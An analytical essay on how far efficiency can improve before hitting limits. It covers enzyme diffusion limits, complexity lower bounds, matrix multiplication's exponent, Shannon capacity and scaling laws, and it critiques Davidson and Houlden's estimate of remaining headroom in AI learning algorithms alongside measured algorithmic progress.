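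Biochemists measure an enzyme's efficiency as k_cat/K_M, where k_cat is the maximum number of molecules one active site can convert per second and K_M is the concentration at which it reaches half that speed. When the molecules are scarce, each enzyme converts them at a rate equal to this efficiency multiplied by their concentration. Diffusion limits this rate. If the enzyme and the molecule were spheres that reacted whenever they touched, the efficiency would be 4πDR (converted to suitable units), where D measures how fast they diffuse and R is the distance between their centres at contact. Typical values give nearly 10¹⁰ per molar per second. A real molecule has to hit the active site, a small part of the enzyme's surface, so biochemists usually put the limit at 10⁸ to 10⁹. According to *Uniform binding and negative catalysis at the origin of enzymes* (Noor, Flamholz and colleagues, 2022),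 John Albery and Jeremy Knowles introduced the comparison with this limit in 1976.

*How far can you go?* lists the enzyme's efficiency as above 10⁸. *Neutron structures of Leishmania mexicana triosephosphate isomerase in complex with reaction-intermediate mimics* gives only 8.9 × 10⁶ for the yeast version, yet also describes it as close to the limit. In water, most GAP combines with a water molecule into a form the enzyme can't use, and most of the difference between the figures probably comes from whether that form is counted. Counting only the usable form raises the yeast figure about 30-fold, which puts it within a factor of four of even the higher limit.

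Most enzymes are far below the limit, though this one's fame has encouraged what *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* calls a "quite pervasive view" that evolution has taken enzymes as far as they can go. *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* models the efficiencies of natural enzymes as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10⁵ with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Against a limit of 10⁸, a typical enzyme falls short by a factor of 1,000, and only about 2% come within a factor of ten. There may have been little selection for faster versions of the rest, since a faster enzyme doesn't increase the output of a chain of reactions if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Some may also be stuck on local optima.

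*The Role of Protein Side Chains in Enzyme-Activating Conformational Changes* infers from the similar active sites of distantly related organisms that triosephosphate isomerase was nearly perfect as long as two billion years ago. We would expect no improvement since then at either a physical limit or a local optimum, so we need the calculation of the limit to tell which one the enzyme reached.

### How a lower bound works

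To prove a lower bound on the number of steps a problem takes, computer scientists have to show that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve it in fewer. They can show that a certain number of steps is enough by writing an algorithm that solves the problem within that number.

A simple case is sorting a list of n different items when the algorithm can learn about their order only by comparing two at a time. The items could be in any of n! orders, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the algorithm must distinguish them all. Each comparison has two possible results, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵐ orders. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts short lists and then combines them, needs at most 18.95 million. That is only about 2.5% above the lower limit,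 so no comparison sort can use far fewer comparisons in the worst case.

The proof doesn't cover algorithms that sort without comparing items. If every item is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program can go through the list once, count how often each number occurs, and write the numbers out in order. This takes a few million steps.

Lower bounds for more general kinds of computation are rare and usually weak. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) derives one for circuits that check a list for duplicates. If the list contains n bits, the circuit needs more than about n(log n)^η gates, where η is an unspecified positive number. This is barely more than the number of gates needed to read the list, but proving even a bound this strong had been a longstanding goal.

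Limits on algorithms are hard to prove, so computer scientists have often relied on conjectures instead. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers conjectured that solving it takes essentially n² steps, and they derived limits for many other problems from this conjecture. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, recounts that in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method whose running time grows as n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% if we ignore constants, but it refuted the conjecture and so removed the basis for the limits derived from it. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted two more widely used conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger version, which concern how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula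 can be true.

### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each is a sum of n products, so the textbook method uses n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can divide a large matrix into four blocks, divide each block into four, and so on, saving an eighth of the multiplications at every level. The total then grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

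The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that the running time of algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how decades of work reduced the best known upper bound to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because an algorithm has to produce n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in the same answer, but he was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument for it.

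In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended it in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) and showed that this kind of argument could not go below 9/4, which left open whether a different kind could. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, applying it repeatedly would shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separately proved minimum. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the version written for the proof checker Lean, about 258,000 lines of code, and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

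The table shows what each exponent would mean for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix if every method used exactly n^ω operations, with no constant factor.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen's method | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best known in early 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| Proved optimum | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 10⁸ |

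On this measure, the best methods of early 2026 could still improve by about a factor of three. A forecaster who assumed that ω was 2 would have expected room for a 30-fold improvement.

A large constant factor can erase the new method's whole gain. For a matrix with n = 10,000 rows, the new method is slower than the older one if its constant is more than three times as large. Compared with the textbook method, it saves a factor of n^0.75, which is 1,000 at that size, before constants are counted. If its constant were a million times the textbook method's (an invented figure), it would break even only at 100 million rows, and a matrix that large would fill ten petabytes at one byte per entry.

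The explicit algorithm in Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) shows where such constants come from. Like Strassen's algorithm, it applies a fixed recipe to blocks of a matrix, but its recipe is far larger. It obtains c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications, and its exponent approaches 9/4 only as c grows. Pass's formula gives an exponent just above 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. The method saves nothing until a matrix is large enough to divide into the recipe's blocks. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

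OpenAI's paper also gives a bound without hidden constants, although the Lean version doesn't include it. An arithmetic circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 5 × 10⁸. The textbook method uses 10¹², so no circuit can improve on it by more than a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. This is an upper limit on k, but only for circuits that do exact arithmetic on the entries. The proof doesn't cover programs that pack several small numbers into one large one.

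The consensus on matrix multiplication overestimated how much room was left for improvement. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, was a surprise in the other direction. Aaronson reports that the standard method, which takes about N log N steps for N samples, had stood since the 1960s. OpenAI proved in November that the best circuits of linear gates need only about N(log N)^(1/2). For a million samples, that is up to 4.5 times fewer if we ignore constants. Someone who judged by how long the problem had gone without improvement would have underestimated the room left.

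### Codes that reach their limit

Engineers have come much closer to a proved limit in communication. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated how fast anyone can send information reliably over a noisy channel. If the channel flips each bit with probability p, its capacity, in message bits per transmitted bit, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When p is 11%, C is about 0.5, so a long message of 1,000 bits needs about 2,000 transmitted bits. A simple code that repeats every bit three times and has the receiver take the majority does much worse. It uses 3,000 bits, and about 3.4% of the message is still wrong. Shannon proved that codes with as few errors as one likes exist for any rate below C, but not above it. He didn't show how to build practical codes.

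For radio signals, the theory gives the minimum power needed to send data at a given rate. Codes took decades to come close to that minimum. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented codes that needed less than 20% more power than the minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed about 1% more, using blocks of ten million bits. So k, the ratio of the power used to the minimum, is about 1.01 for this type of noise. The limit came from a proof, and the code's performance came from a separate test, so there is little left to dispute.

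The limit applies only to sending a given number of bits over a given channel. A company can still save power by compressing its data first or using a better antenna.

### The irreducible term in scaling laws

A simple proof also shows that a language model's loss has a floor. The average loss equals the entropy of the text (how unpredictable it really is) plus a penalty for the model's errors, and that penalty can't be negative. To estimate the floor, researchers train models of different sizes and fit a formula called a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used

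L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and L approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

Their fit gave E = 1.69. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the other two terms add up to about 0.25. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from the published graphs, fitted the same formula, and found E = 1.82, which leaves about 0.16 for the other terms. The two fits used largely the same experiments, but the second leaves over a third less room for improvement.

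A fitted E also depends on the kind of model. Every model in the experiment had a similar design and could use only a limited amount of earlier text. A different design could reach a loss below E if it can use information that these models can't. Shannon's capacity, by contrast, applies even to codes that nobody has invented yet. E is also an extrapolation from a few hundred models to an infinitely large one, and a small error in the formula would change its value.

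Even a forecaster who knew the exact floor on loss could not work out from it how much ability is left to gain. Suppose 1% of tokens require difficult reasoning, and a better model reduces the loss on those tokens from 2.0 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.015, although the model might have become far more useful for research.

### Avoiding the component

Some enzymes get around the diffusion limit. Tryptophan synthase, for example, has two active sites joined by a tunnel, so the product of one reaches the other without diffusing through the cell. The limit still holds for free diffusion, but it doesn't apply to this step.

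A learning system can avoid a limit on matrix multiplication in similar ways. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. If developers replace its matrix with the product of a 10,000-by-100 matrix and a 100-by-10,000 matrix, the layer has two million weights and needs a fiftieth as many multiplications per token. The theorem about ω doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary matrices. Only experiments can show whether the smaller layer learns as well. A training method that needs a tenth as many examples would also need about a tenth as many matrix multiplications, even if each one already used as few operations as possible.

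Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is a more practical example. It usually compares every pair of tokens, so a million tokens require about 10¹² comparisons. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) cites proofs that the running time must grow roughly as n² for n tokens, but these proofs depend on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, given two lists of n binary vectors, finding a pair with no 1s in the same position takes about as long as checking every pair. Chukhin proved a version for circuits with a fixed number of layers, but the hypothesis remains open for general algorithms. Faster methods are also possible when the numbers that go into the attention calculation are small enough.

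Developers don't have to wait for the answer, because they can replace full attention with a method that takes less computation. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) proposes one design and cites several others. If the number of steps grows as n log₂ n, a million tokens require about 2 × 10⁷ steps, or 50,000 times fewer than comparing every pair, again ignoring constants. Such a design doesn't compute the same thing as full attention, but developers only need the model to predict well.

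A bound on a task is harder to avoid than a bound on a component, because it applies to every learning system that performs the task, whatever its design. Alman and Hantao Yu proved that, if the same hypothesis is true, no method whose running time grows substantially more slowly than n² can reliably find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for AI research or defined that task precisely enough to try.

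## How are estimates of the room left in learning algorithms made?

Nobody has proved a limit on how efficiently software could learn to do AI research, so forecasters have to estimate how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden give the most explicit estimate. They think software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI first takes over all AI research. They get this range by comparing that AI with a human learner, then guessing how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

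### The comparison with a human lifetime

Davidson and Houlden call the AI ASARA and define it as able to replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could use for training by the end of the decade.

They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Training ASARA takes 10,000 times as much, which makes it four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

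The comparison is fair only if ASARA and a human expert do equally useful work per FLOP once they have finished learning. Davidson and Houlden assume this because it fits their definition of ASARA. A company that completes the training run in about four months has 10²¹ FLOP per second available, enough to run the equivalent of a million brains. Replacing each of 1,000 researchers with 30 copies running at 30 times human speed takes the equivalent of 900,000 brains.

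The totals being compared also leave out what each learner received before it started. A child inherits a brain that evolution has shaped, and ASARA's designers will have learned from thousands of earlier experiments.

Davidson and Houlden allow for uncertainty by widening their estimate of the gap to two to six OOMs. But Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, accounts for that whole spread. It puts a lifetime of learning at 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two to six OOMs below the training run's 10²⁸. If we accept Carlsmith's range, the estimate therefore leaves no allowance for a training run of a different size.

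### How large will the training run be?

The assumed size of the training run has already changed once. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues used 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put AI five OOMs behind human learning. They added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements beyond human learning, which gave a total of 9 to 17 and their published midpoint of 13. The August paper's midpoint is 11. One OOM of the difference comes from the smaller training run, and the other from a lower maximum for improvements beyond human learning.

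Even 10²⁸ may be too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

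None of these models fully automates AI research, so ASARA may well need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders can't easily judge how much more. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

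The table shows how many OOMs separate ASARA from human learning under different assumptions.

| Computation to train ASARA | If a human lifetime takes 10²² FLOP | If it takes 10²⁴ | If it takes 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, the gap is 0 to 4 OOMs instead of 2 to 6, and the total estimate falls to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Developers would have made the other two OOMs of improvement before ASARA arrived. Davidson and Houlden expect something like this, since less capable AI systems may find the easy improvements first. In the top right corner of the table, ASARA already learns as efficiently as a person, so the estimate of remaining headroom comes entirely from guesses about how far learning can exceed human efficiency.

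### Seven guesses

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a human.

| Source of improvement | Their reasoning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | A brain has far more synapses than it has experiences to learn from | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | An AI researcher spends at most a third of each day learning about AI | 3 to 10 times |
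| Better data | Excellent teaching speeds up learning, and AI could prepare even better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Brains have slow signals and local learning rules, and can't share weights | 3 to 100 times |
| Human variation | Combining the best human genes might add 100 IQ points | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly and doesn't always find the best solution | 3 to 30 times |
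| Coordination | AI systems could exchange internal data instead of words | 3 to 10 times |

The lowest guesses multiply to 10 × 3⁶, or 7,290, which is about 4 OOMs. The highest multiply to 9 × 10¹³, which is about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced the maximum to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives their total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

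They didn't calculate how much the gains overlap, so the size of the reduction is another guess. Overlap would also lower the minimum, which they left at four. The gains from more data and better data, for instance, probably overlap. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites research finding that models need fewer tokens per weight when the data is higher quality. If AI first improves the data, adding more data should help less.

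A better reason to reduce the maximum is that reaching it would require all seven gains to be at the top of their ranges at once. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would exceed 10 OOMs about a quarter of the time and 12 OOMs only about 1% of the time. The gain from more data would account for about two thirds of the variance, so that guess matters most.

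### Is the brain undertrained?

A network is undertrained if it has too many weights for the amount of data it learned from. Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the largest language models of the time were undertrained. They calculated that DeepMind's model Gopher should have had a quarter as many weights and four times as much data. To test this, they trained a model of that size, Chinchilla, on that much data with the same amount of computation, and it outperformed Gopher. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training data per weight.

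The rule follows from their scaling law, L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, for N weights and D tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget, doubling the weights means halving the data. If a and b are equal, the loss is lowest when the last two terms are equal, which gives

D/N = (B/A)^(1/a).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that with a = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, this ratio comes to 20.

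Davidson and Houlden apply the rule to a brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses, which they treat as weights. If the brain receives one data point a second for 30 years, it gets 10⁹, or one for every 100,000 synapses. The recommended ratio is two million times higher. By the formula 6ND, training this brain takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. For almost the same budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) recommends 70 billion weights and 1.37 trillion tokens. By this standard, the brain has about 1,400 times too many synapses and 1,400 times too little data.

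The same formula gives the smallest well-proportioned model that would match the brain's loss. The answer depends on how much a second of experience is worth, so the table varies this value while keeping the brain's computation at 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Value of one second of experience | Weights in the matching model | Tokens | FLOP | Gain from better proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.36 billion | 7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 OOMs |
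| 10 tokens | 3.5 billion | 70 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.6 OOMs |
| 100 tokens | 33 billion | 660 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.7 OOMs |

The top row agrees with Davidson and Houlden's result of four to five OOMs. But one token a second is a low estimate of human experience. Adults read about four words a second, and vision provides far more information than reading, though much of what people see is repetitive or useless for learning. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the top and bottom rows differ by almost four OOMs.

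The top row also has the strange implication that a human adult matches a model with a quarter of GPT-2's weights and less than a hundredth of its training computation. Davidson and Houlden could reply that the brain learns much better than a language model, so its A and B are much smaller. The calculated gain would still be the same if the ratio of B to A and the exponents were the same, since it depends only on those. But nobody has measured the ratio or the exponents for brains, and a learning method so different from a language model's could easily have a different ratio.

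Even then, the calculation implies that a learning method as good as the brain's, with better proportions, could produce a human expert from 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One NVIDIA Rubin GPU could do that in about 15 minutes at its peak 8-bit speed. Davidson and Houlden avoid this conclusion by interpreting their orders of magnitude as greater ability from the same computation. They think there may be much less room to produce the same ability with less computation. But their undertraining argument is an estimate of how much less computation could produce the same ability. If the formula is unreliable when it predicts that an expert needs so little computation, it is also weak evidence for a gain of 100,000 times when computation is held fixed.

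The ratio of 20 may also be the wrong standard for a brain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Companies usually train smaller models on more data than the rule recommends because they also have to pay to run the finished model, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. When data is scarce, the best ratio is lower instead. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the Chinchilla rule assumes every token is new. They found that repeating data eventually does harm, and that developers should then spend extra computation on a larger model.

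*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments on an extreme version of this problem, with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. Very large models could still learn well from so little data if the researchers penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. Combining the predictions of several models helped further. An animal also has limited experience to learn from, so a brain with many synapses per experience could be a good design, because it would use examples efficiently even though it would waste computation.

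Davidson and Houlden recognise that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law. They still think it is probably undertrained, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. Machines don't have this limit, but they might run short of data. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that text on the web grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples each year. If useful data runs out, AI developers will face the same constraint as the brain, unless AI can generate good data itself.

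### Is there any evidence about the limit?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why better learning rules should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times rather than by 300 or three million. Physical laws barely restrict the answer, and the reader said the paper offered no evidence about the limit, not even an informal argument for its range. The reader also worried that the equations and simulations would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

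Davidson agreed that the guess about learning rules was especially ungrounded, since it was meant to cover every improvement that the other categories missed. He said he had interviewed people about how software might surpass the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He accepted that he had probably understated the uncertainty. After the discussion, he added warnings to the paper, including one that some gains could exceed their ranges.

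He disagreed that there was no evidence. He mentioned the comparison between ASARA and human learning, and said that readers could see roughly where the figures for undertraining, relevant data and human variation came from. He also argued that 10 OOMs would be a very large gain by the standards of past technology, and that research might become too difficult for progress to keep accelerating that far. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would reach a distant limit quickly, but it isn't evidence about where the limit is.

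The reader's objection is strongest for the top of the range. Davidson and Houlden give plausible reasons to expect that software can learn better than people do, but those reasons don't establish an upper limit on the improvement. They base the maximums for more data and human variation on rough calculations and give no calculation for the other five maximums.

### The four test questions

Davidson and Houlden did choose a single measure, training efficiency, before they listed the possible gains, but some of the gains don't fit it. Better coordination, for example, increases what a team of AI systems can achieve together, even if none of them learns more efficiently. To include human variation, they had to convert IQ points into computation, and each such conversion adds another uncertain assumption. A rough calculation suggested that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning corresponds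 to about 30 points, so 100 points correspond to a tenfold increase.

Many of the brain's constraints don't apply to machines, and language models already avoid several of them by sharing weights, using non-local learning rules and training on trillions of tokens. Yet Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA, which will presumably have the same advantages, will learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Their estimate therefore requires future software to combine these advantages with whatever makes human learning efficient. If the two are partly incompatible, multiplying the gains from each overstates the room for improvement.

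The main alternative to undertraining is that the brain's proportions suit a learner with little data. The two hypotheses predict different effects from removing synapses. According to the Chinchilla formula, if a brain gets one token's worth of experience a second, removing 90% of its synapses would raise its reducible loss (the part of the loss above E) by less than 1%. If so, selection should have favoured animals with far fewer synapses, because synapses use a lot of energy and these animals would have learned almost as well. If the extra synapses help animals learn from limited experience, that benefit justifies the energy they use. This is an adaptationist argument, but it assumes only that selection can remove something that uses a lot of energy and brings almost no benefit. Researchers could also test the idea on artificial networks by giving them as little data per weight as a brain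 gets and measuring how much worse they perform when made smaller.

The seven guesses don't have to match any observation, so changing them can't worsen the estimate's quantitative fit. Suppose ASARA needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a human lifetime of learning takes the same amount, and the brain isn't undertrained. The other six gains, at their minimum of three times each, then give a total of 2.9 OOMs, or less if they overlap. Replacing the maximum gain of 30 times for better learning rules with the reader's three million would instead raise the top of the published range from 16 OOMs to 21.

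## What does measured algorithmic progress say about the room that is left?

Forecasters can also look at how much software has already improved. Suppose a new training method needs a hundredth as much computation as an old one to reach the same performance. The old method was then at least 100 times less efficient than the best possible method. If the old method falls short of the best by a factor k_old, the new one falls short by k_new, and the gain is G, then

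log₁₀ k_old = log₁₀ G + log₁₀ k_new.

Since k_new can't be less than 1, measuring G gives a minimum for k_old. But it doesn't constrain k_new, the figure a forecaster needs. If software has improved by six OOMs since some starting point, the limit could be seven or 20 OOMs from that point, and the record of progress so far would be the same.

The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. DeepSeek's method was therefore at least 1.7 orders of magnitude short of the best possible efficiency. Magic's own method could be close to the limit or very far from it.

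### How fast has software improved?

A review in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that software efficiency is growing about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Over six years, efficiency would grow a millionfold at the tenfold rate, 64-fold at the low end of the interval and about 16-billion-fold at the high end. The review draws mainly on four studies: two by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), one by Aaron Scher, and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The ranges below mix 95% intervals, an 80% interval and the spread between individual results.

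| Study | Estimated gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly the training computation they needed fell. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

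The other method is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The review's author, who worked on that study, calls the objection potentially devastating.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates measurements of algorithmic progress. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% as much computation to train. This is a 33-fold gain only if we leave out the computation used to train BERT. A company building the most capable model in the world has no better model to distill, so it can't get the same gain.

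The review still estimates that software improves several-fold each year, because different methods agree on that much, but it describes the larger estimates as puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see where a million-fold gain could have come from.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a partial explanation. The 2024 study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations responsible by running ablations, which remove or replace one component of a network to measure how much more computation it then needs to reach the same loss.

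Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations that the team didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to account for the measured progress.

Overlap between gains also matters for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which multiplies seven guessed gains. In the ablations, overlap removed about a third of the OOMs. The same reduction would lower their maximum from 14 OOMs to about nine, close to the ten they chose, but would also lower their minimum from four to under three. Their seven gains may overlap more or less than the parts of a small network do.

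Much of the missing progress may come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Almost all current models are transformers, which use attention to relate tokens to each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. In the current version of their paper, the transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI quotes 6.3 and 26.

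The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. Suppose the reducible loss is aC^(−α) for an LSTM and bC^(−β) for a transformer, where C is training computation. To match a transformer that uses C, the LSTM needs more computation by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

This factor is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with scale if β is larger. The figures of 6.3 and 26 imply that it grows roughly as C^0.42, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

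Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical large run in 2023. They estimate that the switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction to the balance between weights and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360, so the older estimate of 22,000 is only 6.5 times higher.

The LSTM therefore fell short of the best possible method by a factor of at least eight in a tiny run and at least several hundred in a large one. Anyone who claims that a learning method is near optimal should specify the amount of computation as well as the measure of optimality.

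LSTMs also look like an example of a local optimum. A 2016 study by Klaus Greff and colleagues found that many variations on the design brought little benefit. A forecaster who relied on those results would have concluded that little room for improvement was left, but a very different design, the transformer, was about to overtake the LSTM.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline model. If a company trained the same kind of transformer every year with more computation and never improved its software, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Someone who extrapolated the 63% figure would be forecasting discoveries from growth that involved none.

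These results come from small networks, with at most 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so the gap might have been smaller if the LSTMs had used better settings. Later work found settings that almost closed a similar gap between SGD, an older training procedure, and its successor, Adam, which many researchers had considered much better for transformers.

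Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that large gains at a fixed amount of computation are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. Bostrom and Sandberg asked why evolution would not already have found a better design, and one of their answers, that the search may have been unable to reach it, applies here too. A method that helps only in large runs is expensive to discover, and researchers will probably never try it in a large run if it does worse in small ones. Magic's 50-fold gain over DeepSeek suggests that well-funded researchers can miss large gains.

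### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of model recipes and training data experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models using combinations of recipes and collections from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

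At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they raised efficiency 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold per year.

The data gain may be smaller for large models. A small model benefits from carefully selected text because it has little capacity, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues better recipes. Many changes to model design were useful mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a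 benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

If most progress came from data, the room left depends partly on how much better the data can get. Developers can improve a fixed collection by filtering it, but there is a limit. Beyond that limit they need new text, and Patel and Han didn't test whether AI could generate it.

Steven Byrnes, a winner of the prize for criticising Cannell's work, divides progress into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He stresses that he has never trained a language model, and most of the numbers are guesses.

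| Kind of progress | Example | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Sending each token through only part of the network | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
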